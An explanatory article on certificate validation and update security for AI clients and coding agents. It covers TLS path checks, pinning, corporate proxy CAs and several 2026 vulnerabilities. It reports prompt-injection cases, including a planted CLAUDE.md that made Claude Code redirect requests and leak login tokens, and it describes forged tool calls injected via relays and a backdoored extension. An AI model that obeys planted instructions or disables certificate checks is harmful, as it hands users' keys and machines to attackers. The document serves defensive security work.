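# Certificate Validation and Update Security in AI API Clients, Plugins and Agents

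## What an AI client has to verify, and the tools it has for it

An AI client is software that sends requests to a language model over the internet and uses the answers. Examples include desktop chat apps, command-line tools and libraries inside a company's website. The model runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the client reaches it through the provider's API (application programming interface), a fixed format for programs' requests. AI clients share two old security problems with browsers and package managers. They send secrets to a remote server, so they need certificate validation to tell that server from an impostor. They also download new code from time to time, so they need update security to tell genuine files from altered ones.

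Among AI clients, a security failure can do the most harm in agents, because they carry out actions chosen by the model. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, for which a chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent buys the tickets and books the hotel. Similarly, a coding agent edits files, runs commands and installs packages on a developer's computer.

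### One session of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent first needs an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify the account to charge. Anyone who presents the key gets access. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can read the key from an environment variable (a named setting that programs read when they start). So far, the agent has not relied on anyone outside the machine.

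The agent then looks up the provider's host name, gets a numerical address, connects to that address and sends the key with the request. It trusts the server with the key, which anyone who stole it could also use.

The client trusts the server again when the response arrives. Besides text, a response can contain a tool call, a structured part that names an action and its arguments. For example, the action might be "run a shell command" and the argument the command that starts the test suite. The agent executes the call and returns the output, and the model replies with the next call. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and how it can be attacked. If somebody tampers with a tool call in transit, the agent executes the tampered version with the developer's own authority.

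Some of an agent's tools belong to third parties. Agents commonly connect to outside data and tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers those data and tools, either on the same machine or over the internet. An agent processes messages from any remote MCP server it connects to, and vendors disagree on how far they should guard against a hostile one. Researchers at Pillar Security showed that such a server could run code on the Windows machine of a developer who connected to it with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw but replied that malicious MCP servers are outside its threat model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026).

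The agent also downloads new versions of itself and may update its plugins. Plugins are add-ons that give an agent new instructions, tools or code (vendors also call them skills or extensions). Some clients download a model file, usually from a public hub such as Hugging Face. This file contains the stored numbers of a model that will run on the user's own machine. Each download requires trusting both whoever runs the server and whoever made the file, and these are often different organisations.

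### The right server and the right bytes

An AI client uses channel authentication to verify that it is connected to the right server. It uses artifact authentication to verify that an artifact, meaning any file it keeps and uses after the connection has closed, contains the right bytes and comes from the right publisher.

Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX owns, runs its own marketplace for extensions. On 29 October 2026, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, the marketplace served a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor said up to 5,000 users were affected, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

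The altered file looked like the real extension except for some code at the top, which ran as soon as the editor loaded it. That code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that may log in to the machine over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. It also opened a tunnel to the attacker's server and sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports these details from the security firm Phorion. On most machines the attacker could not have logged in, because switching on SSH needs administrator rights. The planted key, the startup scripts and the report to the attacker did not depend on SSH being switched on.

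An editor that checked the marketplace's certificate without a single mistake was connected to the right server, namely Cursor's, and it installed a backdoor all the same. Even the publisher's name on the listing was correct. "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real," Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security. (Phorion had reported finding the file on Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors share. Sharma disputes that Open VSX was affected.)

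In a 2017 talk covered in eWeek's *How The Update Framework Improves Security of Software Updates*, Justin Cappos of New York University said that the padlock in a browser shows a secure connection to a server, but not whether the server has a valid update or whether someone has broken into it.

Cappos leads The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems. Its specification requires the design to be secure even without TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. The client checks signatures on the files, so it can accept a good file from a server it doesn't trust. But these signatures don't verify the server at the other end of the client's API connection, so they can't prevent the client from sending its API key to the wrong server.

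A tool call in a model's response can do as much damage as a small program, yet Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. The agent therefore has no way to verify the response itself, and its only evidence that the response is genuine is the connection it came over.

### Keys, signatures, digests and certificates

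Most of the checks rely on a key pair, which is two related numbers generated by a computer. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Computing the private key from the public one is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. An API key is more like a password than either of these keys, because the client has to send it to the server with every request, whereas a private key never needs to leave its owner's machine.

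A digital signature is a number that the owner computes from a message *m* and the private key *sk*:

σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Anyone with the public key *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns "valid" for the message the owner signed and "invalid" if even one bit of it has changed. Xie and colleagues restate the standard security requirement that an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they choose must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. This guarantee holds only if nobody has stolen the private key and *pk* belongs to the person one thinks it does.

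A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest from a file of any size, and changing one letter in the file gives a completely different digest. A good digest function also makes it infeasible to find two different files with the same digest, so in practice a publisher vouches for a whole file by signing its digest. An unsigned digest gives limited protection because computing it requires no secret, and an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the digest beside it.

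A digest gives much more protection if it reached the client earlier than the file or by another route. Version pinning relies on this. A developer or marketplace fixes a plugin, dependency or model to one exact version, usually by its digest or by a commit identifier, the fingerprint that the version-control system Git gives to each saved state of a project. The client must then compare what it received with the pin. Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four widely used coding agents did not do this, which let a repository's owner swap a pinned plugin for other code.

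A client also has to verify whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named server or software publisher, and a certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs such statements. Clients come with a list of the CAs they accept, called the trust store, so they need to know only those CAs' keys in advance, not every server's. But a client depends on every CA on its list, because a careless one can sign a false statement about somebody else's server.

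Code signing applies the same machinery to software. The publisher signs a program, and the operating system or installer checks the signature before running it. This check would probably have stopped the altered extension if Cursor's editor had required a signature that only Anthropic could make. That assumes nobody had breached Anthropic's systems, which Anthropic confirmed to Microsoft, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Sharma proposed monitoring what extensions do once they are running, which is a sensible second defence but starts later.

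A file with a valid signature can also be the wrong file. The Update Framework's *Security* sets three conditions for a secure update system: it finds the latest updates promptly, it downloads the correct files, and checking for or downloading them causes no harm. In a rollback attack, the attacker breaks the first condition without forging anything, by serving a genuine but outdated version with a vulnerability that the publisher has since fixed. In a freeze attack, the client keeps getting files it has already seen and does not detect that newer ones exist.

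### What TLS provides

TLS (Transport Layer Security) applies these tools to a single connection. The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, is designed to let the client authenticate the server, allow only the two endpoints to read the data, and make any modification of the data detectable, even if an attacker completely controls the network.

A connection begins with a handshake. In the usual form the client sends a random number and its half of a key exchange, the server replies with the other half, and both sides compute the same secret keys without ever sending them. The server then proves who it is, in three encrypted messages:

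1. Certificate contains the server's certificate.
2. CertificateVerify contains a signature over the handshake so far, which the server makes with the private key that matches the certificate. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, but the copy is useless without that private key.
3. Finished contains a checksum of the handshake, which the server computes with the newly agreed keys. It ties the server's identity to those keys and exposes any change to the earlier messages.

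After the client has answered with a Finished message of its own, both sides encrypt everything they send.

TLS does not hide the length of the data. A bigger gap is that Rescorla's specification leaves developers who build on TLS to decide how to interpret certificates. A client that does not check the certificate it receives has an encrypted connection but does not know who is at the other end. Client authentication is optional in TLS, and model providers generally rely on the API key for it.

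### Five positions for an attacker

What an attacker can achieve depends on where they sit. Five positions cover most of the known cases.

1. On the network path, for instance as the operator of a café's wireless network, an attacker can read and change whatever the client fails to protect, but against a client that validates certificates properly can do little beyond blocking traffic and observing its size and timing.
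2. In control of a name or a configured address, an attacker receives connections that the client opens of its own accord, API key included, and can present a valid certificate for that name.
3. Running a relay, a service that the user has chosen to place between client and provider and that decrypts and forwards the traffic, an attacker can read every prompt and key and rewrite every response.
4. In control of a repository or registry, an attacker can give an altered file to everyone who installs or updates from it, over connections on which every certificate check succeeds.
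5. Holding a publisher's signing key, an attacker can make a malicious file that passes the signature check, though they still need a way to deliver it.

The configured address may be the easiest of these to attack. The firm Forever Security wrote a CLAUDE.md file, a plain text file of instructions that Claude Code reads in a project folder. The instructions were to save a small settings change that redirected the agent's requests to the researchers' server, presented as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code complied in about half of the tests. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Certificate validation doesn't prevent this, because the server is the one named in the settings. The firm modeled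 its test on a hostile file it had found on a customer's computer, which was meant to make OpenAI's agent Codex install a malicious package.

One product can face attackers in several positions at once. Shortly before Pillar Security published its finding about hostile MCP servers, OpenCode confirmed a breach of a different part of its business, a hosted service that held users' provider keys and forwarded their requests. Fixing one problem would not have helped with the other, because the two had a "different target and attacker position", as Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told Infosecurity Magazine.

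A stolen signing key takes the most planning to defend against, because malicious files signed with it pass the usual check. The Update Framework is designed on the assumption that keys will leak. It requires signatures from several keys for the most important decisions, and a quick way to replace a compromised key.

### Why agents raise the stakes

Browsers and package managers have faced all five positions for decades, but an attacker can gain more from them when the client is an agent. A forged answer in a chat window is false text, which a person reads and may doubt. An answer to a coding agent can contain file edits, shell commands and dependency changes, so an intermediary that alters it can change the code itself, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*,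 adds that the agent inherits the developer's privileges and can act with little or no human review.

Many agents ask before they run a command, and an attentive user might catch a strange one. It is hard to know how many users keep that safeguard on. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately weak relays as decoys and observed 401 sessions already running in autonomous mode. People who send their traffic through an unknown relay are probably less careful than most, so the figure cannot be generalized to all agents, but an attacker at such a relay would find sessions where no user is approving commands.

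Updates also often install without the user watching. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's native installation checks for a new version at startup and periodically while it runs, installs it in the background and switches to it at the next start; by default, users have to update copies from package managers such as Homebrew themselves. A 2025 notice in GitLab's advisory database adds that Claude Code also updates its editor extensions. When agents install from a registry automatically, one malicious entry can spread to all of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares this risk to poisoned packages in ordinary software libraries.

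Turning off automatic updates can delay security fixes. The GitLab notice described a flaw that let an attacker read files on a developer's machine, and automatic updates delivered the fix. Anomaly released its fix for OpenCode without a security advisory, so users who update manually had no warning that they needed it.

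## How a client checks a server's certificate

Because model providers do not sign their responses, an agent's safety depends heavily on the client checking the server's certificate. A TLS library normally does this during the handshake, before the client sends its API key.

Three internet standards cover the check. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (RFC 5280; Cooper, 2008) defines how to follow a chain of signatures from a trusted CA down to a server. *Service Identity in TLS* (RFC 9525; Saint-Andre and Salz) gives the rules for comparing names. Rescorla's TLS 1.3 specification adds the server's proof that it holds the private key.

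### A chain of three certificates

Suppose that in December 2026 an agent connects to api.modelhost.example, the API of a fictional provider. The provider got its certificate from a fictional CA, Northgate.

| Certificate | Owner | Signer | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Northgate Root | Northgate Root | Already in the client's trust store |
| Intermediate | Northgate Issuing CA | Northgate Root | May sign server certificates but may not create further CAs |
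| Leaf | api.modelhost.example | Northgate Issuing CA | Valid from 1 November 2026 to 1 March 2027, for use by a server |

A CA typically keeps the root's private key offline and does its daily signing with an intermediate. During the handshake, the server sends the leaf first and then the intermediate. It can leave out the root because the client has to get its roots from another source; a root sent by the server would prove nothing about the server. Rescorla recommends that clients handle extra certificates and unusual ordering, since some servers are badly configured.

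The client arranges these certificates into a path. Cooper counts the path from the root's end and leaves out the root itself, so the intermediate is certificate 1, the leaf is certificate 2 and the length *n* is 2. Along the way the client keeps track of three main values:

- the issuer name that the next certificate must have, at first "Northgate Root"
- the public key that must verify the next signature, at first the root's
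- a countdown of how many more CA certificates the path may contain, at first *n*

The client verifies the signature on the intermediate certificate with the root's public key. It also checks that the current time falls within the validity dates, that Northgate has not revoked the certificate, and that the issuer's name matches the expected one. It then replaces the expected name and key with the intermediate's own, lowers the countdown, and runs the same checks on the leaf. The client now has the leaf's public key, which it needs for a last test of the server.

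### What gets through when one check is missing

Suppose an attacker runs the wireless network in a café and diverts the agent's connection to their own server. A client that makes every check will break off the handshake. If the client skips one check, what the attacker needs depends on which one.

If a client doesn't check signatures, an attacker can forge a certificate for api.modelhost.example by putting their own public key in it, entering "Northgate Issuing CA" as the issuer and filling the signature field with random bytes. A client that verifies signatures but accepts any root is hardly safer, because the attacker can use free software to generate a root, an intermediate and a leaf in seconds. The signatures in this chain are all valid, and the certificates can even carry Northgate's names.

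The date check rejects expired certificates. To exploit a client that skips it, an attacker needs an expired certificate for the host and the matching private key. They might have found these on a discarded disk or kept them from when they owned the domain. Checking revocation does not replace the date check, because a CA may remove a certificate from its revocation list once the certificate has expired.

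The client should also check that every certificate in the path except the last has a field marking its owner as a CA, as Cooper requires. Suppose an attacker owns coffee.example and has a legitimate certificate for it from Northgate. The attacker uses that certificate's private key to sign a new certificate for api.modelhost.example, and sends the client a path of three certificates: the intermediate, the one for coffee.example, and the forgery. Every signature is valid and the path starts from a trusted root, but the client should reject it because the certificate for coffee.example doesn't mark its owner as a CA. If a CA certificate also lists the permitted uses of its key, those uses must include signing certificates.

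The countdown catches the attacker's certificate even if Northgate's intermediate mistakenly issued it with that CA mark. The count starts at 3 because the chain has three certificates. Processing the intermediate lowers it to 2, and then to 0 because the intermediate may not create further CAs. The client then finds coffee.example acting as a CA, which requires a count above 0, so the check fails. Some CA certificates also carry name constraints, which limit them to issuing certificates for, say, one company's domain. If a client ignored those constraints, anyone who broke into that company's CA could present a certificate for the model provider.

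The leaf also has a permitted use, in this case identifying a server. A client that ignored this restriction might accept a certificate that a CA had issued for another purpose, such as signing email, perhaps under looser rules. CAs can mark such restrictions as critical, and a client that cannot process a critical field must reject the certificate.

### Matching the name

If the client skips the hostname check, the attacker can present the certificate for coffee.example unchanged, since it is genuine, current and meant for a server. Anyone with a domain can get such a certificate for free, so a missing hostname check is probably the most useful gap for an attacker after a missing signature or root check.

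"Service Identity in TLS" (Saint-Andre and Salz) requires the client to list the names it will accept before it looks at the names in the certificate. For an AI client, the accepted name is normally the host name in the configured API address. The client must compare that name only with the certificate's list of alternative names. It must not use the older Common Name field to identify a server, because that field is free text.

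The client ignores case when it compares the server's hostname with the names in the certificate. A wildcard must be the whole leftmost part of a name and matches exactly one part, so *.modelhost.example covers api.modelhost.example but not eu.api.modelhost.example. An IP address must match exactly.

The client must also ignore any intermediate names it receives while looking up the server's address. An attacker who tampers with the lookup can therefore send the client to another machine but cannot change the name the client checks for in that machine's certificate.

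### Revocation

If someone steals a server's private key, the CA has to revoke the server's certificate before it expires. The CA can publish a revocation list, a signed list of revoked certificates' serial numbers that clients download and search. It can also report the status of a single certificate through OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol. In TLS 1.3, the server can send a recent OCSP response with its certificate, so the client doesn't have to request one from the CA.

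Cooper includes revocation among the basic checks but leaves open how a client gets a certificate's revocation status. Python, Node.js and Go do not look it up by default. Most builds of cURL don't either, though builds that use Windows' own TLS library do.

One reason is that an on-path attacker can block the client's revocation check. The check doesn't protect a client that connects without an answer, while a client that refuses to connect will fail whenever the CA's revocation service is down. So for most AI clients, a stolen key stays usable until the certificate expires, which in the example is 1 March 2027, whatever Northgate does in the meantime.

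### The proof of the private key

The attacker can also connect to the real api.modelhost.example, save its certificates and present them in the café. The checks on the path, name and dates will all succeed.

The client verifies the signature in the CertificateVerify message with the leaf certificate's public key, which stops an attacker who has only copied the certificate. Replaying an old message fails because the signature covers the client's random number, which is new for each handshake. An attacker could get a valid signature by relaying the client's messages to the real server, but then the client and the real server share the encryption keys, and the attacker can only forward data they can't read. Rescorla requires the client to end the handshake if the signature is wrong.

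### Defaults and off-switches

Saint-Andre and Salz say that an automated client should end the connection and log an error if the names don't match. Developers may offer a setting that disables this, but it must be off by default.

The software that most AI clients use to make connections follows that rule. It includes Python's low-level ssl module and two popular libraries built on it, requests and httpx. (The official Python libraries for OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs have used httpx since 2023.) It also includes Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser; Go, a programming language with its own TLS code; and cURL, which is both a command and a library. All of them normally check the path and the hostname, but each has a way to turn these checks off.

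| Software | CAs it accepts by default | Off for one request or connection | Off more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python ssl | The operating system's | `check_hostname = False` and `verify_mode = CERT_NONE` on one context | Replacing `ssl._create_default_https_context`: all of urllib's default connections in the process |
| requests | certifi, a copy of Mozilla's list | `verify=False` on the call | `verify = False` on a session: all its requests |
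| httpx | certifi | `verify=False` on a one-off call | `verify=False` on a client object: all its requests |
| Node.js | Mozilla's list, built into Node | `rejectUnauthorized: false` in the request's options | `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0`: the whole process |
| Go | The operating system's | `InsecureSkipVerify: true` on one connection | The same setting on the shared default transport: every request that uses it |
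| cURL | Usually the operating system's | `-k` or `--insecure` on the command | `insecure` in the `.curlrc` file: every cURL command the user runs |

A bare `ssl.SSLContext()` in Python is an exception, because it verifies nothing unless the programmer enables verification. The safe starting point is `ssl.create_default_context()`.

Python, Node and the cURL library also let a programmer turn off only the hostname check. The code still rejects a self-signed certificate in a test, so it appears to verify certificates, but it accepts the attacker's certificate for coffee.example. Go's switch turns off both checks, so a programmer who wants only one has to write it by hand.

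The scope of a setting that turns off certificate checks matters more for agents than for most programs. In Python's requests library, `verify=False` on a single call to an internal test server exposes only that call, although before version 2.32 an unverified first call in a session could leave later calls to the same host unverified too. `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` turns off checks for the model API, remote MCP servers and downloads. Because it is an environment variable, any Node program the agent starts also inherits it, and follows it unless that program's code sets the verification option itself.

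According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, one supervisor process hosts all of a user's background agents and inherits the environment of whichever terminal started it. If the user had turned off certificate checking in that terminal with an environment variable for a quick test, the setting could presumably also apply to agents started from another terminal days later.

A project's settings file could also disable the check, because Claude Code can read environment variables from it. Anthropic has prevented this in some cases. Cloud sessions ignore the Node variable that turns off the check if it comes from a settings file, and desktop sessions in which the app manages the provider connection accept it only from the user's or organisation's settings. However, local sessions in the desktop app's Code tab with a claude.ai login accept it from any settings file, so a downloaded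 project could include a file that disables the check.

### Why people switch it off

People usually turn off validation because a connection that should work fails with an error message that mentions a certificate, and few of them want less security.

This probably happens most often on company networks, because many companies decrypt their employees' traffic to look for malware and leaked data. The company's proxy accepts the connection in the provider's place, creates a certificate for api.modelhost.example on the spot, signs it with the company's private CA, and opens a second connection to the real provider. Technically, this is the same interception as the café attack, using a root certificate the company made itself, and a client that doesn't trust the private CA is right to refuse the connection.

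The IT department therefore installs the private root in the operating system's trust store on every laptop. But Node and certifi include their own lists of trusted roots and by default do not read the system's. Every website then loads in the browser but the coding agent fails, which looks like a bug in the agent.

Cisco describes such a case with the Claude Code extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Neither excluding api.anthropic.com from decryption nor installing certificates in Visual Studio helped. The fix was to supply the CA through Node's own `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` variable. Cato Networks' *Fixing TLS Inspection Issues for Claude Code* gives the same remedy for the same failure on machines where the operating system already trusted the inspection root.

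Certificate checks can also fail on internal servers. A team that runs an open model on its own hardware may give the server a self-signed certificate, because creating one takes a single command and no paperwork. Since version 3.13, Python's default SSL context also rejects certificates with certain formal defects that earlier versions accepted, and homemade CAs often have such defects.

A setting that turns off certificate checking fixes all of these problems in one line. But it disables the check for every connection the client makes, including those on a café's network when the employee takes the laptop there, and not just those through the company's proxy.

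### Adding the private CA

The safe remedy is to tell the client about the additional CA and leave every check on.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default accepts root certificates from both Mozilla's list and the operating system's store. A company root in the system store should therefore work without further settings, unless Claude Code was installed through npm, Node's package manager, and runs on a Node version before 22.15, which cannot read the system store. This limitation may explain the failures that Cisco and Cato Networks describe. Affected users can update Node or set `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` to the path of a file containing the company's root. Claude Code's status screen shows this path whether or not the file loaded, but users can check the debug log to confirm that it did.

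For Codex, OpenAI's *Authentication* says to set `CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE` to a file of CA certificates before logging in. The setting applies to the login, to normal HTTPS requests and to WebSockets, which are long-lived connections for streaming. If it is not set, Codex uses the more general `SSL_CERT_FILE`. OpenAI's *Environment variables* confirms that `CODEX_CA_CERTIFICATE` takes precedence if both are set.

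`NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` adds to Node's list of trusted CAs, whereas `SSL_CERT_FILE` in httpx and `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` in requests replace the whole list. A file used with either of the last two should therefore contain the public CAs as well as the company's root. If it contains only the company's root, it will work in the office but fail on any network without the proxy, and the user may turn off certificate checking after all.

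Adding a CA is much safer than switching off validation, because only someone with that CA's private key can exploit it. But Saint-Andre and Salz assume that a client that trusts a CA trusts every certificate the CA issues, so the company's CA can impersonate the model provider, the package registry, the update server or any bank. The company's proxy can read API keys and prompts and could alter tool calls. Anyone who steals the CA's key can do the same to any machine that trusts the CA and whose traffic they can intercept.

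There are two ways to limit this. One is to add the CA only to the client that needs it, since every program that reads the operating system's store would trust a root added there. The other is a name constraint, if the CA serves only internal servers and never has to impersonate outside ones. Putting the constraint only in the root certificate is unsafe, because Cooper allows clients to ignore it there. It belongs in the certificate of an intermediate CA that does the daily signing while the root's key stays offline.

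Common tools mark self-signed certificates as CA certificates by default. If a developer adds one to a trust store to reach a single test server, anyone who has that server's private key may be able to impersonate every other server.

### Certificate pinning

Certificate pinning goes in the opposite direction and shortens the list. The client accepts only a specified certificate or key for a server, instead of any that a trusted CA has signed. In a common form, the developer stores a set *P* of public-key digests in the client, which then accepts a server only if the normal validation succeeds and

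SHA-256(*pk*) ∈ *P*

where *pk* is the public key in the server's certificate. Pinning protects against a wrongly issued certificate from some careless public CA, and against a CA that someone has added to the machine. It suits AI clients in one respect, since a client usually sends its API key to only a few hosts, and the developer knows them in advance.

Pinning causes problems when the server's key changes. If the provider has to replace a stolen key overnight, every client with the old pin stops working at once. If the client also pins its update server, and that key changes too, the client can't download the new pin. Developers can include a backup pin for a key that the provider has generated but not yet used, though someone then has to keep that key safe for years. Pinning is often risky for outside developers because they don't control when a provider changes keys. Browsers once let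 any website pin its keys but withdrew the feature, partly because site owners could accidentally lock out their visitors.

Pinning also breaks on company networks, because the proxy's certificate has a different key. A developer can make an exception for CAs that the user or company has added, but then the pin no longer protects against those CAs. Claude Code and Codex both support added CAs, but strict pinning would reject the certificates those CAs issue.

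Claude Code has a milder option. If a user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_CERT_STORE` to `bundled`, the client ignores the operating system's list of CAs, including any that someone has added. It still accepts any CA on Mozilla's list, so a change of server key doesn't break the connection.

Saint-Andre and Salz also caution about pins that users create by accepting a certificate with the wrong name after a connection fails. They want strict pins to come only from prior configuration. A user looking at an error message is poorly placed to judge whether the certificate is the right one.

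### Shorter certificate lifetimes

Pinning a whole certificate is also becoming impractical, because certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for public certificates, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in steps. Apple proposed the change. According to DigiCert, Google had earlier promoted a 90-day limit but quickly voted for Apple's version. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 certificate issuers that voted were in favour. *Shorter certificates are coming* (Helme) gives the schedule, and the last column is calculated from it by simple division.

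| Date of issue | Maximum validity | Certificates a server needs per year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

CAs will also have to confirm more often that a customer still controls a domain. They could once rely on a confirmation for 398 days. The limit was 200 days as of July 2026 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), and *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025) gives 10 days as the eventual limit. Nobody will want to do this by hand, so providers will have to automate renewal.

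The schedule for shortening certificate lifetimes partly makes up for clients that never check revocation. A thief who steals a server's key on the day its certificate takes effect can use it against those clients for up to 200 days under the present limit, which falls to 47 days in March 2029.

A client that pins the certificate itself can't connect after a renewal unless it has already received the new pin. From 2029, a desktop app left closed for two months will have missed at least one renewal. Pinning the public key avoids this problem if the provider keeps the same key when it renews, but common renewal tools generate a new key each time unless the administrator configures them to reuse the old one.

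Keeping the same key when renewing a certificate also gives up much of the benefit of short lifetimes. The new certificate is public and contains the same public key, so someone who stole the private key can download the new certificate and keep impersonating the server.

A client that pins a CA's key instead of the server's keeps working through ordinary renewals, but it fails if the provider changes CA or the CA retires that key. This kind of pinning works best for a company that runs its own model servers under a private CA, because the company decides when to replace its CA's key and the Forum's limits apply only to publicly trusted certificates.

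## AI software that skipped the certificate check

Some software ships with the certificate check turned off, which exposes users who never changed a setting. In 2026, public advisories described this fault in three products that handle AI traffic or models: Emlog Pro, a program for running blogs; Coder's AI Bridge Proxy, a relay for coding agents; and Amazon's SageMaker Python SDK, a library for training and deploying models.

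Each flaw has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also notes any known exploitation.

| | Emlog Pro | AI Bridge Proxy | SageMaker Python SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | CVE-2026-67598 | CVE-2026-55436 | CVE-2026-1778 |
| Advisory date | 3 August 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 2 February 2026 |
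| Affected versions | Up to 2.6.23 | From 2.30.0 until the fixes | All before the fixes |
| Fixed versions | None listed by 14 August | 2.32.7, 2.33.8, 2.34.2 | 2.256.0, 3.1.1 |
| Attacker's position | Between the web server and the model provider | Between the proxy and the Coder server | Between the model's container and a download server |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| CVSS 4.0 score | 9.1 | None given | 8.2 or 8.7 |
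| Exploitation, according to CISA | Proof of concept | None | None |

Scores are comparable only within one version of the scale. Emlog's flaw scores 9.1, which counts as critical, but on the older version it ties with Coder's. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) sometimes adds its own assessment, but its pages *CVE-2026-67598 Detail* (2026) and *CVE-2026-55436 Detail* don't include one.

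"Proof of concept" means that someone has published a demonstration, so nobody is known to have abused any of the three flaws. That is fairly weak evidence that nobody has, because an attacker can read the traffic and pass it on while the victim's connection still works and the answers are normal.

### Emlog Pro

Emlog Pro is a PHP program that runs on a website's server and has AI features that send requests to a model provider with the site owner's API key. According to the CVE Program's *Emlog Pro 2.6.23 TLS Certificate Validation Disabled in ai.php* (2026), the file `include/service/ai.php` turned off both `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER`, cURL's check of the certificate chain, and `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST`, its check that the certificate matches the server's name. Both were off in `send()`, `sendStream()`, `sendImageRequest()` and `fetchSearchHtml()`, and Emlog had no option to turn them back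 on. VulnCheck's *Emlog Pro 2.6.23 TLS Certificate Validation Disabled in ai.php* credits Ilhomjon Rustamov with finding the flaw.

Suppose the owner asks Emlog's AI feature for help with a post while an attacker controls a router between the web server and the provider.

1. Emlog opens a connection to the provider, and the attacker diverts it to their own machine.
2. That machine presents a certificate the attacker made. Emlog checks neither who signed it nor which name it contains. The attacker holds the matching private key, so the handshake succeeds.
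3. Emlog sends its request with the API key in a header. The attacker can now use the key from anywhere until the owner revokes it.
4. The attacker forwards the request to the real provider and receives a genuine answer. If they pass it on unchanged, the owner sees nothing unusual.
5. Alternatively, the attacker writes a tool call into the answer, with arguments of their choice. The tools within reach include `query_database` and `update_config`.
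6. Emlog hands the tool call to the code that executes such calls, which has no means of telling that the model didn't write it.
7. If Emlog follows the usual agent loop, it returns the tool's output to the model in its next request. That request also passes through the attacker, who can read the results of the database query.

The missing certificate check was all the attacker needed to steal the key and inject the command. Replacing the stolen key addresses only that theft. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-67598*, a page labelled as AI-generated, recommends replacing every provider key in Emlog immediately. If an owner does this before repairing the code or switching off the AI features, Emlog will send the new key over the same unverified connection.

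The damage a forged tool call can do depends on which queries and settings the two tools accept, which the CVE record doesn't specify. The function `fetchSearchHtml()` may also be vulnerable. Judging by its name, it downloads pages of search results, and an attacker could plant instructions in such a page for the real model to follow. If so, fixing only the requests to the provider would leave this function vulnerable.

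Intercepting the connection is harder here than in the café example because a web server usually sits in a data centre. The attacker would have to compromise a router or network operator along the route, or tamper with the lookup of the provider's address. Someone who runs Emlog on an office or home network is easier to attack.

No fixed version is listed, but owners can edit the file to restore both checks in all four functions, or route the traffic through a proxy they control that checks certificates properly.

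### Coder's AI Bridge Proxy

Coder makes a platform on which organisations run remote development environments. Coder's *AI Bridge Proxy* describes an optional proxy that decrypts developers' traffic to Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub Copilot. The proxy forwards the requests to AI Bridge, which authenticates and logs them. This interception is deliberate, and each client has to trust the proxy's own CA.

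The fault was in the AI Bridge Proxy's connection to the Coder server. Coder built the proxy with goproxy, an open-source Go library whose default connection settings included `InsecureSkipVerify: true`. Coder's code replaced these with secure settings only if an administrator had configured an upstream proxy (a further proxy for outgoing traffic). The default configuration had no upstream proxy, so the AI Bridge Proxy accepted any certificate, according to OSV's *Coder's AI Bridge Proxy skips TLS certificate verification in default configuration* (2026).

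A coding agent behind this proxy could check certificates correctly and still expose its user's key, because it can check only the first of the two connections. No error message or setting would have shown the user that the second connection was unprotected.

An attacker on the second connection could take the session tokens that identify users to Coder, any provider API keys users had supplied, and the full text of prompts and responses. The advisory mentions only interception, but its severity score also includes a serious loss of integrity. An attacker who could replace a response could presumably add a tool call for a coding agent to run, as in the Emlog case.

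To intercept the traffic, the attacker could impersonate another machine on the local network or falsify the lookup of the Coder server's address. They could also redirect the traffic without tampering with the network by changing the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, which took effect under the insecure settings.

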